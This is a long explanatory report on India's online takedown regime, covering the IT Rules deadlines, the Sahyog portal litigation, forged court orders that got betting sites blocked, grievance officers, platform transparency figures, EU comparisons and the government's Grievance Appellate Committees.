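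Software can receive notices better than a person can because it runs around the clock and can log exactly when the three hours began. It can also block a post for viewers in India and preserve a copy. The IT Rules require platforms to keep removed material and related records for 180 days in case investigators need them.

Software can help authenticate a notice by checking the sender's account, the officer's rank, the cited provision and whether the address leads to anything. It can't easily detect a plausible forgery or the use of an officer's stolen password. In a doubtful case, a person should call the office that supposedly sent the notice, using a number from a source other than the notice.

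Deciding whether a post is unlawful requires judgement about facts and context. The same video of an assault may incite violence in one post and be part of a news report in another. Defamation depends on whether a statement is true, which a platform usually can't establish in three hours. A language model can translate the post, summarise the law and flag weak notices, and may well do so better than a tired employee. But somebody still has to decide whether the company should refuse to remove the post, and take responsibility for the legal risk.

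The rules do not require the platform to make this assessment. If it complies, it keeps safe harbour even if the notice was wrong, whereas if it refuses, it may have to defend the post in court as though it were the publisher. A Meta employee quoted anonymously in The News Minute's article told the news outlet Newslaundry that the company has to comply because it would otherwise lose that protection. A company could therefore save money by automating the whole sequence and never looking at the content, with almost no legal risk.

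The News Minute describes a case that looks like the result of such a process. The news site Scroll posted a report about people in Kashmir who had received no compensation a decade after being injured by pellet guns, and Instagram made it unavailable in India. Scroll posted the story again with a photograph that did not show the injuries, and Instagram restricted that too. Scroll said the post stayed up on Facebook and Threads, which Meta also owns. An employee who had read the report and judged it unlawful would presumably have removed it from all three platforms.

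Lawyers have questioned whether platforms can meet the new limit. A commentary published by Chambers, a legal directory, accepts that the limit helps the government act against harmful content but raises concerns about due process, free expression and feasibility. At least at X, the number of requests alone does not rule out human review. X reports receiving 29,118 government requests to remove content in India in the first half of 2025, or about 161 a day. If each took ten minutes to assess, X would need slightly more than one reviewer on duty around the clock, or about five full-time employees. Bursts of requests, particularly during protests, are harder to handle, as are questions that need a lawyer who knows the relevant state's law. The earlier 36-hour limit gave platforms time to find such a lawyer.

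### The Sahyog portal and the case against it

The Home Ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C) runs the Sahyog portal, which went into service in October 2024. The ministry says the portal is meant to automate sending notices to intermediaries. An authorised official enters the details, the portal delivers them to the right company, and both sides can follow what happens next. The software replaces letters and emails, but the officer still decides whether to send a notice.

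Use of the Sahyog portal grew quickly. An Indian Express investigation counted 130 takedown orders through the portal from October 2024 to April 2025, according to a commentary on Mondaq. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that the same newspaper counted more than 2,300 orders to 19 platforms in the twelve months to October 2025. If the two counts are comparable, more than 90% of the orders went out in the last six months of that period.

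The Wire also examined the ministry's manuals for the portal and argues that they make it easy to delete posts in bulk "without much application of mind". This is plausible, because an official who can paste a hundred addresses into a form can easily submit them without opening each one. But an official could do the same by email, and a portal could require the officer to enter a separate reason for each post.

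X's main argument is that section 79(3)(b) only describes when a platform loses its immunity, and that an official who wants content blocked must use section 69A and follow the Blocking Rules. X has also complained that a great many officials can send notices and that they follow no uniform standard. The Software Freedom Law Centre, an Indian digital rights group known as SFLC.in, argues that notices sent through Sahyog leave users "in the dark", with no effective way to challenge a removal.

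The government replies that a notice under section 79 is not a blocking order. It informs the platform that content is unlawful, and the platform may refuse and defend its position in court without the immunity. The government also argues that illegal material spreads too fast for the slower procedure. The first argument is a fair reading of the statute, and X's figures give it some support. X complied with about 91% of requests in the first half of 2025, leaving roughly 2,500 at least partly unmet. But that count covers government requests of every kind, and a company with less money or a less combative owner may see no real choice but to comply.

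Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court ruled for the government in September 2025. He held that *Shreya Singhal* concerned an older set of rules and did not determine how to read the 2021 rules. He also held that X, as a foreign company, could not invoke the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to citizens. X and DigiPub, an association of Indian digital news publishers, appealed to a larger bench of the same court.

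The later challengers do not face the citizenship objection. In February 2026 the comedian Kunal Kamra and the senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani filed separate petitions in the Bombay High Court against both the portal and the October 2025 amendment. They argued that the grounds for removal were too vague to be constitutional. The new rank requirements do not address this argument, because a Joint Secretary may still act on any content that any law prohibits.

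The government then asked the Supreme Court to take over all four cases. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reports that on 22 July 2026 the court halted the High Court proceedings while it considered the request. The stay left the portal running. No court seems to have issued a final ruling on the portal's legality by early December.

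Meanwhile, courts in other cases have pushed for wider use of the portal. The Gujarat High Court directed X to join Sahyog, and in August X asked the court to modify that direction, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). In October, in a matter about child sexual abuse material, the Supreme Court said it expected "much more" of the portal than it can do now. Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026) reports that the judges thought it could help find and remove such material. The portal would then detect content as well as deliver takedown orders, and software would select content before any officer had seen it.

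If X eventually wins, most notices will have to go through the committee in Delhi, which could not hold hearings on as many notices as the government sends now. The government would then have to send far fewer or persuade parliament to change the Act.

### How much content the notices cover

The published totals count different things, so it is easy to misread them side by side.

| Who counted | Period | Number | What the number counts |
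|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Express, from official data | October 2024 to October 2025 | More than 2,300 | Orders through Sahyog to 19 platforms; one order may list many posts |
| X | January to June 2025 | 29,118 | Government requests to X, whether or not it complied |
| Central government | March to July 2026 | 298,000 | Web addresses that authorities asked platforms to remove |
| Meta | July to December 2025 | 41,400 | Posts, comments, accounts, pages and groups that Meta restricted in India |
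| Meta | January to June 2026 | 5.44 million | The same as the row above |

*Cybercrime crackdown* (Ranjan, 2026) reports that state authorities sent about 244,000 of the 298,000 web addresses, or 1,600 a day. I4C sent about 51,000, many of them connected with fraud and investment scams, and everyone else sent only about 3,000. Platforms received about 1,950 addresses a day from all sources, but some headlines presented the states' share as the total.

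These figures give a rough idea of whether the senior officers have time to consider each case. If one officer signed for each of India's 28 states, that officer would handle about 57 addresses a day with no days off. An eight-hour day would allow about eight minutes for each, which is tight but far more than the 77 seconds that the older figures imply for a wiretap order. The Secretary reviewing the notices would have about 1,740 addresses a month to check, which would take 29 hours at one minute each. Real workloads must be very uneven, because states differ in size and some have probably authorised several officers.

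Fathima Zahra H reports in *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* that Meta's restrictions in India rose from 41,400 in the second half of 2025 to 5.44 million in the next six months. (A lakh is 100,000.) India accounted for a fifth of the content Meta restricted under local laws worldwide, second only to Indonesia. The new total averages about 30,000 items a day, some fifteen times as many as the authorities were asking all platforms combined to remove.

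Meta said that most of these restrictions reflected automated compliance requirements and that the number of individual orders had not risen by a similar amount. The most likely explanation is the duty, binding since February, to detect exact copies of content the platform has already removed on official orders. One officer's notice about one video can therefore lead software to remove thousands of copies that neither the officer nor anyone at Meta has seen. Reviewing 30,000 items a day at ten minutes each would take more than 600 people working eight-hour shifts.

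So in practice the rank requirement applies only to the first removal. That is reasonable for a video of child abuse, which is illegal wherever it appears, but much less so for a politician's speech or a clip of a riot, because someone may repost the same clip to criticise or disprove it. The IT Rules require human oversight of detection tools, but they do not require anyone to check individual matches.

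In August 2026, before Meta published these figures, reports circulated that it was blocking posts in India automatically. The government's fact-checking unit called such reports misleading, according to *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* (Mishra, 2026). The unit said that Meta's API integration, a direct link between computer systems, dated from 2025 and that Meta had asked for it. It added that only authorised officers can initiate a notice.

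The denial and Meta's later disclosure can both be true, because the government was describing how a notice starts and Meta was describing what happens after it arrives. It is unclear whether a Meta employee reads a new notice before the company blocks the post it names. Meta's explanation also doesn't separate copies of officially removed posts from other automated restrictions, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 5.44 million items resulted from an officer's decision.

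### The forged court orders

A platform or internet provider must also obey a genuine court order, and in 2026 somebody exploited this duty. Reuters journalists Munsif Vengattil and Aditya Kalra revealed in November that the Department of Telecommunications had told internet providers to block 129 betting websites based on two High Court orders that did not exist.

The Pioneer's *India blocked 129 betting sites on two forged high court orders* reports that at 8:59 on a Sunday evening in July, the department received an email from a supposed lawyer with what looked like an order of the Rajasthan High Court. Two days later the department directed providers to block 34 sites. In August another supposed lawyer sent an order in the name of a judge of the Allahabad High Court, and eleven days later the department had 95 more sites blocked. The second document carried the court's seal and a QR code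 of the kind courts use for verification, but the code led to an unrelated web page that displayed only a case number.

The department failed to authenticate the court orders, though its officials had days to do so, not three hours. Their published correspondence shows that they discussed the complaints and asked for a report on the action taken, but evidently nobody confirmed the orders with the courts. The internet providers then received a genuine direction from the ministry. A careful employee at a provider might have looked up the attached order, but had little reason to doubt it. As in the Reliance Infocomm wiretap, people handled the documents but nobody called to verify them.

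Neither order appeared in the courts' online registration records, which a program could have searched in seconds. The Rajasthan High Court's registrar told Reuters by email that the order "appears to be fraudulent". A program that only tested whether the QR code opened a page would have accepted the forgery, but a person who scanned the code would probably have noticed something wrong. The best arrangement is for software to check every order against the court's records, and for an official to call the court whenever the search finds nothing.

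The department told an inter-ministerial meeting that it had faced a dilemma, since ignoring a court order could expose its Secretary to proceedings for contempt of court. That risk explains why officials hesitate to refuse an order, but it doesn't explain why they failed to verify one. On 13 November the department told providers to restore the 95 sites, without giving any grounds. It did not include the other 34, although the order against them was just as false. Gambling is largely illegal in India, so few people will miss the sites, but a false order would also work against a newspaper. By early December the government was considering a way to authenticate court orders, according to Free Press Journal's *India Plans Court Order Verification Mechanism After 129 Betting Websites Were Blocked*.

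Forgers have also imitated the police. In November X told the Delhi High Court that it had received fake notices in the name of Delhi Police seeking to block the accounts of two digital rights groups, SFLC.in and the Internet Freedom Foundation. The police have opened a case.

### Telling the user

The user whose post disappears has the strongest motive to check the officer's rank, the cited law and the notice itself, but often never sees the notice. When Instagram restricted the Scroll report, it said only that it had acted under India's IT Rules. In the Haryana case, the High Court held that natural justice requires the authorities to give the user a copy of the notice when they send it to the platform. The judge read this duty into the rules, which do not mention it.

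Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 MeitY issued an advisory calling on platforms to share government notices with the users affected, and to explain the action taken and the alleged violation. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under section 69A. It makes the platform responsible for informing users, whereas the High Court gave that task to the authority that issued the notice. The advisory's legal force is doubtful, because the proposal to make such advisories binding was still a draft when Hindustan Times reported on it in August.

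Platforms could automate this step almost completely. The program that blocks a post can identify the account that published it and the notice that led to the block, and can send the user that notice at once. It would need exceptions, for instance where disclosure would warn a suspect or identify a victim. For most posts, though, automatic notification would add a human check, done by the user at no cost to the state.

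### Contacts for authorities in the European Union

European law requires platforms to have a contact for the authorities, but the contact need not be a named employee. Article 11 of the EU's Digital Services Act obliges intermediaries to designate a single electronic point of contact for authorities. Under article 13, a company without an establishment in the EU must also appoint a legal representative in a member state, who can be liable for the company's breaches. The representative may itself be a company, so a firm that offers the service can fill the post. Article 12 does limit automation, but only in communication with users, who must have a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. The e-Evidence rules, which have applied since 18 August 2026, concern access to data and not the removal of content. They let authorities in one member state send orders directly to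 a provider's establishment or representative in another, which normally has ten days to produce the data and eight hours in an emergency. A judge, court or prosecutor must issue or approve these orders, so the EU reserves that decision for an independent official but lets the company choose how to organise its handling of the orders. A 2021 EU regulation gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order, a shorter deadline than India's. Where an authority orders the removal of illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the platform must normally tell the user about the order and the reasons for it. In India, such notice is so far the subject of one High Court ruling and an advisory.

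## Complaints to a platform's grievance officer

Users can also ask a platform to remove a post, or to restore one it has removed. In India, they complain to the platform's grievance officer under rule 3(2) of the IT Rules. WhatsApp received 34,306 complaints from Indian users in October 2026, according to Sakshi Post's *WhatsApp's Big Crackdown! Over 44 Lakh Indian Accounts Banned* (2026). An officer who did nothing else for 22 eight-hour days would have had about 18 seconds for each, so other people or software must be doing most of the work.

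### Who must act, and by when

A platform has to publish the officer's name and contact details on its website or app, and explain how to complain. Both users and victims can complain, so a woman whose photograph appears on Instagram does not need an account there. The complaint can be about a breach of the rules or almost anything else about the service, including a locked account. The Quint reported that in 2022 WhatsApp asked complainants to email its grievance officer with an electronic signature, and to include the phone number if they were writing about a particular account.

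The time limit depends on the subject of the complaint. The old and new limits in the middle three rows below come from MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, an FAQ on the February 2026 amendment.

| Step | Before 20 February 2026 | Now | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge a complaint | 24 hours | 24 hours | Grievance officer |
| Resolve an ordinary complaint | 15 days | 7 days | Grievance officer |
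| Resolve certain removal requests | 72 hours | 36 hours | Not stated, but probably the grievance officer |
| Remove intimate or impersonating content | 24 hours | 2 hours | The intermediary |
| Decide a user's challenge to a removal (large platforms) | A "reasonable time" | A "reasonable time" | The intermediary, with the officer overseeing |

The 36-hour limit covers most of the content that platforms must tell their users not to post, such as obscene material or posts harmful to children. The ordinary seven-day limit still applies to copyright complaints and to complaints that rely only on the catch-all category of content that breaks some other law.

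The last column is based on how the rules word each duty. Acknowledging and resolving complaints are the officer's tasks. The 36-hour provision does not name anyone, but it qualifies the officer's duty to resolve complaints, so it most likely applies to the officer too. For intimate images, the wording is "the intermediary shall", so the company must take "all reasonable and practicable measures" to remove the content.

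This division is also practical, because the two-hour limit applies at night and on public holidays, and no officer could meet it alone. The text lets a company meet it with shifts of moderators, software or both.

### The officer who must live in India

A small discussion forum can appoint a contractor or someone living abroad as its grievance officer, but a large platform's Resident Grievance Officer must be an employee living in India. The best-known dispute over the post was about these conditions. In June 2021 Twitter (now X) named an employee in California as its grievance officer for India. It then filled the post with a "contingent worker" hired through a contractor, and the Delhi High Court objected. In August 2021 Twitter appointed a permanent employee in India. A court can easily check where an officer lives and who pays their salary, but it is much harder to find out whether the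 officer has any influence over the answers that users receive, and the Twitter dispute did not depend on that.

### Intimate images and impersonation

In July 2025 the Madras High Court directed MeitY to explain what a victim should do when someone circulates intimate images of her without her consent. MeitY responded with its *Standard Operating Procedure to curtail dissemination of Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) content* (2026). Under it, a victim can press the platform's report button, write to the grievance officer or go through a "trusted flagger", an outside organisation the platform has accepted as a source of reports. She can also use the government's cybercrime portal, the police or a government support centre for women. The platform's time limit starts when she reports the image, so she need not contact the grievance officer.

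MeitY's October 2025 procedure still gives platforms 24 hours. On 10 February 2026 the ministry sent it to the state governments again and asked them to translate and publicise it. On the same day, the ministry published the amendment that cut the limit to two hours. Victims who rely on the translated procedure may therefore think a platform has 24 hours rather than two.

Software can do much of this work because the test is whether the content is "prima facie" (on its face) intimate. The victim does not have to prove that she never consented. Image classifiers are good at detecting nudity, and a moderator can confirm most cases in seconds. It is harder to decide whether the complainant is the person in the picture or someone acting for her.

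Complaints about impersonation require even more judgement, although the two-hour limit is the same. An account in a politician's name may be a fraud or an obvious joke, and a program comparing the account's photograph with the politician's face would find a match in both cases.

Once a large platform has removed an image, the procedure calls for it to look for copies by computing a hash, a short code derived from the file, and searching for other files with the same or a similar code. The platform also sends the hash through the Sahyog portal to I4C for a shared database. One victim's complaint can therefore lead to many removals that nobody considers individually. Most victims want this, because they would otherwise have to find and report every copy themselves.

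In *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026), an order of 15 October on child sexual abuse material, the Supreme Court of India included proper notice and a way to complain among the safeguards for a national database of hashes and web addresses. A wrong entry in such a database could lead every platform that uses it to remove a lawful image.

The legal basis for hash matching of adult intimate images is less certain. The procedure relies on rule 4(4), the rule on detection tools. When MeitY wrote the procedure, the only copies that rule covered were copies of content removed on official orders, not of images a platform had removed because a victim complained. The procedure also contains a disclaimer that it does not amend the rules. The draft amendment of March 2026 would make such procedures binding, but MeitY also proposed requiring them to be consistent with the existing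 rules.

### One month at WhatsApp

Large platforms must publish monthly reports on complaints and automated removals. The October 2026 figures in the table come from Sakshi Post, and those for April from Republic World's *WhatsApp's Crackdown Intensifies* (2026).

| WhatsApp in India | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 5,470,958 | 4,429,500 |
| Banned before any user reported them | About 1,350,000 | 1,052,700 |
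| Complaints received | 19,189 | 34,306 |
| Appeals against bans, among those complaints | 9,421 | 15,328 |
| Safety complaints, among those complaints | 211 | 194 |
| Cases in which WhatsApp acted on a complaint | 486 | 571 |

In October WhatsApp banned an account in India about every 0.6 seconds. Spending one minute on each ban would have required about 420 full-time reviewers. Sakshi Post reports that WhatsApp uses both automated systems and trained analysts, and checks accounts at registration, during messaging and after other users report or block them. The figures do not show how many bans an analyst reviewed beforehand, but at this rate it seems unlikely that analysts examined more than a small share.

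About 3.4 million of October's bans were not proactive, so they presumably came after a user reported or blocked the account. Yet only 194 safety complaints arrived through the grievance channel. Nearly everyone who wants WhatsApp to deal with a scammer seems to use the buttons in the app. Most people who write to the grievance officer want their own account back or need some other kind of help.

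WhatsApp acted on 1.7% of October's complaints, but it defines "acted on" narrowly. According to NDTV's article on the report for December 2021, WhatsApp counts a case only if it bans an account or restores a banned one because of the complaint. An appeal that an employee reads carefully and rejects does not count as acted on, nor does a complaint from someone who only needed help with a feature.

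Even if all 571 cases were restored accounts, fewer than 4% of the 15,328 appeals succeeded. This could mean that the bans were nearly all correct, or that whoever or whatever handled the appeals seldom questioned the original decision, and the reported figures would look the same either way.

In August 2026 WhatsApp locked a number of users, including some in India, out of their accounts while it reviewed them. Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp reacts as multiple accounts, including in India, put under review* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged that errors can occur but did not say what had triggered the reviews. At a hypothetical error rate of 1%, October's bans would have wrongly affected about 44,000 accounts, nearly eighty times the number of complaints that led to action. However, WhatsApp may correct many mistakes through in-app review requests, which the complaint figures may leave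 out.

WhatsApp could afford to have people read every complaint. At ten minutes each, the October complaints would have taken about 5,700 hours, a month's work for 33 full-time employees. But the monthly number of complaints has grown about a hundredfold in under five years, from 335 in February 2022 by The Quint's count, while bans have roughly tripled.

Meta's older reports give more detail about how it answered complaints. Instagram users in India sent 12,084 complaints in March 2024, according to DT Next. Meta gave users tools to solve the problem themselves in 5,776 cases (48%). It reviewed the other 6,308 and took action on 1,817. For someone locked out of an account, a link to a recovery page may well be the best answer, and sending it requires no human judgement. A user who disputes the removal of a post needs a person or a system to review it.

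These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the companies. *India IT Rules Compliance Reports*, a dataset of filings by Google, X, Pinterest and others, cautions that figures from different sections of the reports are not comparable. Meta (2024) also noted that its report did not cover all of its enforcement.

### The rules that mention automated tools

The monthly reports do not cover human review because rule 4(1)(d) does not require platforms to report it. Indian Kanoon's *Section 4 in Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)* (2021) reproduces the rule, which requires large platforms to publish details of complaints, the action taken and the number of items they removed through proactive monitoring with automated tools. They need not disclose how many complaints a person read, how long the answers took or how often the company reversed a decision.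 If the reports also gave the number of complaints that an employee decided, the public would learn much more about the officer's role than it does from the number of bans.

Rule 4(4) goes further by requiring human oversight and periodic review of detection tools. The measures must also be proportionate to users' interests in free speech and privacy. But the rule sets no interval for the review and does not require the platform to publish the results. A company might reasonably comply by sampling removed posts each month, having people who know the relevant languages judge them again, and comparing error rates between languages.

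The oversight duty applies to measures "deployed under this sub-rule", which means tools for finding rape and child abuse material and copies of officially removed content. Software that bans spammers probably falls outside it, in which case most of WhatsApp's automated bans would not be subject to the one rule that requires human oversight of such tools. The same sentence of the rule also mentions a review of "any automated tools" the platform deploys, which could be read more broadly, but in context the phrase seems to refer to the same detection measures.

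Before a large platform removes a user's content "on its own accord", Rule 4(8) requires it to notify the user and give reasons. The platform must then give the user a fair chance to dispute the removal. The Resident Grievance Officer must oversee the mechanism that handles these disputes. A program can easily send the notice within the same second that it removes the post.

The rule covers "information, data or communication link", so it may not apply to someone who loses a whole account. Someone whose post is removed after a complaint, even a malicious one, may also have no right to advance notice, because the platform has arguably not acted on its own accord. Both users can still complain to the grievance officer under rule 3(2), as WhatsApp's banned users do.

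### Whether supervising a system resolves a complaint

The officer's duty to "resolve" complaints under rule 3(2) is harder to interpret because rule 4(8) requires only oversight. Lawyers usually assume that different words in the same rules have different meanings, which suggests that resolving a complaint requires more than overseeing the process. The appeal provisions also suggest this, since users appeal from a decision of the Grievance Officer.

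Large platforms have a good argument that their Resident Grievance Officer need not decide every complaint personally. The officer is "responsible for the functions" in rule 3(2), and a person can be responsible for work that others do. The volume of complaints supports this reading, because no large platform could comply if the officer had to decide every case, and courts are reluctant to read a rule in a way that makes it impossible to obey. If the officer may delegate the work to employees, nothing in the text clearly prevents delegating some of it to a program.

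This argument is weaker for a small forum, because the phrase "responsible for the functions" does not apply to its officer. The stricter wording therefore applies to the platforms with the fewest complaints. This is fairly reasonable, because an officer who gets three complaints a week can read them.

A large platform's grievance officer can probably satisfy the duty by overseeing an automated system, provided that the system resolves complaints. A program resolves a complaint, in the ordinary sense of the word, if it reads the appeal, checks the account's history, and either restores the account or gives a specific reason for refusing. Sending everyone the same paragraph and closing the ticket does not resolve a complaint, whether a program or an employee does it. Rule 4(6) supports this test by requiring large platforms to give reasons for their action or inaction "to the extent reasonable".

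For the oversight to be real, the officer would also have to be able to reopen cases, see the error rates and have the system changed. No court appears to have decided how much personal involvement rule 3(2) requires. Indian law on electronic records largely answers the separate question of whether an automated acknowledgement has legal effect.

### The argument over short deadlines

Industry and digital rights groups object that very short deadlines push platforms to automate. The Internet Freedom Foundation argued in February 2026 that the new limits left no time for meaningful human review and would lead platforms to remove too much. The short notice made this more likely. Platforms had ten days to comply, according to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq. In that time a company can lower the threshold at which its software removes a post, but can hardly recruit and train moderators in a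 dozen languages.

MeitY says it made the amendment because AI tools can now produce highly realistic fake images, voices and videos. In its answers to common questions, it lists the resulting harms, including fraud by impersonation, fake intimate images and misinformation that threatens public order. These are reasons for the amendment as a whole, and MeitY does not explain there why the limit should be two hours rather than, say, six. The case for speed is still strong for intimate images, because other users can save and repost them within minutes. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request.

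A person can look at a picture within two hours, but usually can't get the poster's side or find someone who understands a joke in Assamese in that time. The objection is therefore weak for most nude images and much stronger for alleged impersonation, where the decision often depends on context.

The incentives matter at least as much as the deadline. A platform that misses the deadline risks losing its safe harbour, while the rules expressly protect it when it removes content in response to a complaint. Rule 4(8) sets no fixed deadline for restoring a post removed by mistake. A cautious company will therefore remove doubtful posts first and may be slow to restore them. The rules allow it to reduce the damage by hiding a post immediately and having an employee check it within a day, but skipping the check saves money and carries little legal risk.

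### The European rule on contact with users

Article 12 of the EU's Digital Services Act entitles users to a contact point that lets them communicate "directly and rapidly" by electronic means and is not wholly automated. A company may therefore offer a chatbot as long as users can also reach a person, and it need not publish that person's name.

In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that X had breached this article in its dealings with Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher. X had restricted the visibility of his account, and he could not get a proper explanation through its help centre. Ireland's media regulator supervises many of the largest platforms because their European headquarters are in Dublin. In September 2024 it began reviewing platforms' contact points and reporting tools. Court rulings on article 12 still seem to be rare.

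Article 12 guarantees users contact with a human but not a human decision. Article 20 governs decisions on complaints about a platform's own moderation, though it exempts small companies. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. The European wording therefore lets software do most of the processing but requires a person to take some part in the decision. In India, a user who receives only template replies knows the officer's name and can appeal to the Grievance Appellate Committee, but the IT Rules do not expressly entitle that user to an answer from a person.

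## Appeals against platforms and telecom companies

An Indian user who gets a template reply from a platform's grievance officer can appeal to one of the government's Grievance Appellate Committees. Telephone and broadband customers have a separate appeal process within the company.

An appeal should offer more than a second run of the same software, which would normally give the same answer, with any difference due to chance. A different decision-maker may notice what the first one missed. Fresh consideration means looking at the whole case again, including whatever the user has added since the first decision. Reasons that address the complaint show the user whether anyone understood it, and they give a court something to check.

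On appeal, a second model from another developer, given the user's explanation, might catch many of the first model's mistakes. But two models trained on similar data may fail on the same cases, and a court can't call either of them to explain a decision.

The European Commission provisionally found in October 2025 that European users of Facebook and Instagram could not explain why they were appealing or attach evidence in Meta's complaint system, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Human or automated reviewers would therefore have had little information beyond what the original software had processed.

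### The Grievance Appellate Committees

Rule 3A of the IT Rules gives each committee a chairperson and two whole-time members. One of the three sits *ex officio* (by virtue of another post), and the other two must be independent. A user has thirty days to appeal after receiving the grievance officer's answer. The user can also appeal if the officer misses the deadline, though the rule doesn't specify when the thirty days begin if no answer comes.

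The committee must conduct the whole procedure online and "endeavour" to decide within thirty days. The platform must comply with every order and publish a report of its compliance on its website.

Rule 3A does not let the members pass the decision on an appeal to anyone else. They may "seek assistance from any person" with suitable expertise, such as a lawyer or an engineer. The rule does not mention software, but few people would object to a program that translated a complaint, provided the members still decided the appeal.

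Kumar, Singh and Sood (2025) describe the online portal in a government technology magazine. The appellant registers using Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number. Software assigns the appeal to a committee by type of complaint and alerts the platform, which has 96 hours to respond. Once the committee has decided, the software sends the decision to both sides.

People do the work in between. An assistant manager summarizes the case, the members record whether they agree and add remarks, and the chairperson makes the final decision. The summary deserves more attention than it gets, because a busy member may read little else. A language model could probably write a good one, but if it left out a fact, the people deciding the case might never see it.

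Kumar and colleagues also suggest adding AI tools "to automate decision-making processes", without specifying which decisions. Software that spotted incomplete appeals would fit easily within rule 3A. But the rule requires the government to appoint people to decide appeals, so the government would have to amend it before a program could replace them.

### How many appeals the committees hear

The figures for June 2024 come from News On AIR's *Govt Informs 1,065 Cases Filed & 937 Disposed by Grievance Appellate Committees* (2024), and the later ones from SFLC.in's *The Grievance Appellate Committee*. All are running totals since the committees began work in early 2023.

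| Date | Appeals received | Appeals closed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2024 | 1,065 | 937 |
| 8 January 2025 | 2,322 | 2,081 |
| September 2025 | 5,276 | 5,087 |
| 26 November 2025 | 5,989 | 5,815 |

Between January and November 2025 the three committees together closed about 350 appeals a month. If each committee sat for 22 eight-hour days a month, it would have about ninety minutes for each appeal. The chairpersons have other government jobs, so the actual time must be shorter, but a person clearly has time to read every case.

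The workload is manageable because so few people appeal. WhatsApp received 15,328 appeals against bans in October 2026, more than two and a half times as many as the committees received about all platforms in their first 33 months. One person SFLC.in interviewed said the government required Aadhaar verification because it had expected an overwhelming number of appeals. If a tenth of WhatsApp's unsuccessful appellants appealed to a committee each month, the caseload would be about five times what it was in 2025.

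By January 2025, users had obtained relief in 980 of the 2,081 closed appeals, or 47%, according to The Hans India's *Safe internet*. Under 4% of appeals to WhatsApp itself succeeded. But people who persist as far as a committee probably have stronger cases on average, so the 47% can't be used to estimate how often platforms make wrong decisions.

Committees also sometimes close appeals without deciding them. *Hijacked, Then Terminated* (Bansal, 2026) describes *Prakash Kumar Singh v. Union of India*, in which the Delhi High Court on 9 October 2026 restored an appeal that a committee had closed without deciding the merits. *GAC Can't Reject Account Suspension Appeals Due to Lack of Information* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports the court's holding that a committee can't dispose of an appeal merely because the platform has not supplied information. Without this rule, a platform could defeat an appeal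 by not responding.

An appeal can also succeed before anyone decides it. SFLC.in filed several appeals. YouTube restored one client's channel immediately after the group appealed, and WhatsApp restored another client's account, although the group never received a decision on that appeal. The committee's alert most likely led someone at the company to look at the file.

The group's other two appeals concerned a blocked Google account, and both failed. The committee rejected the first because it considered Gmail a service provider and not an intermediary, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's broad definition of an intermediary. It rejected the second saying only that it was not a suitable forum for the complaint. People presumably made these decisions, but the reasons they gave were no more helpful than a platform's template response.

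### When the committee is late

The thirty-day target is not binding, and users have begun to ask the courts to enforce it. On 5 July 2026 Instagram permanently disabled an account with about 13,000 followers that belonged to the Delhi branch of the Students' Federation of India (SFI), the student wing of a communist party. Instagram said the account "may be associated with" another that had broken its rules, but did not identify the other account. Jha reports in *Delhi High Court asks Centre to decide SFI's plea* that the students wrote to Meta's grievance officer on 9 July, received no response and appealed to a committee on 12 August. On 24 September a judge said he expected a decision within three weeks.

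The students could get that order because the committee is a public body. Sarthak Bhagat, whose Instagram accounts Meta had disabled, asked the same judge to make Meta restore them. He had used the in-app review and received no specific reasons, and his appeal to a committee had also been pending for more than thirty days. Jha explains in *Instagram account block by Meta has to be challenged* that the judge refused in October because Meta performs no public function, so the constitutional remedy was not available against it. Bhagat would have to bring an ordinary civil suit.

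Courts also send users back to the committees. In the Delhi High Court's *Reepak Kansal versus Union of India and Ors* (2026), three lawyers complained about WhatsApp bans. WhatsApp told the court it had lifted all three bans, but the lawyers said their old data was still missing. The judge told them to go to a committee through the grievance officer, citing a 2025 ruling in which two judges did not accept that the committees were an ineffective remedy.

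Meta now makes the same argument. In December 2026 it told the court that a leader of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, should first go to its grievance officer about posts featuring the politician Rahul Gandhi. The Youth Congress leader alleges that Meta restricted the posts automatically, according to Hindustan Times' *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts* (2026). The court will hear the case on 18 January.

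### Who controls the committees

Critics object that the government appoints the people who decide what a platform must remove or restore. When it created the three committees in January 2023, it made the head of I4C, which operates the Sahyog portal, the chairperson of one. I4C's head could therefore preside over a user's appeal about a post that I4C had asked a platform to remove.

SFLC.in says the other members were retired officials and retired private-sector staff, and the committees included no experts in law or human rights. It found no official update on the membership since January 2023.

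The arrangement can be awkward because the government appoints the committee members and may also take a public position on an appeal before they decide it. In July 2026, the Delhi High Court gave a committee fifteen days to decide a lawyer's appeal for the removal of a video by the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee about eating beef, which she said insulted Hindu deities. According to IANS's *Delhi HC asks GAC to decide plea against Dhruv Rathee's YouTube video* (2026), the central government's lawyer argued at the same hearing that the platform should already have taken the video down.

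In interviews with SFLC.in, defenders of the committees said that users need a cheap option before going to court, especially when a platform ignores them. Many users had complained of deleted accounts and received no reply. Two of each committee's three members must be independent, and the relief rate suggests that the committees don't simply side with the platforms.

This answer is a good one for a shopkeeper locked out of WhatsApp, because ministers have no interest in the outcome of that appeal. It is less convincing when the appeal concerns political speech or the account of an opposition party's student wing. Outsiders cannot judge whether the members are independent in such cases without reading the decisions, which the committees do not publish.

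SFLC.in filed a right-to-information request for the committees' reasoned orders, the names of the companies involved and the grounds for keeping the orders private. The ministry replied that the cyber law division did not maintain the orders or the list of companies, and that it had no record of the reasons for secrecy.

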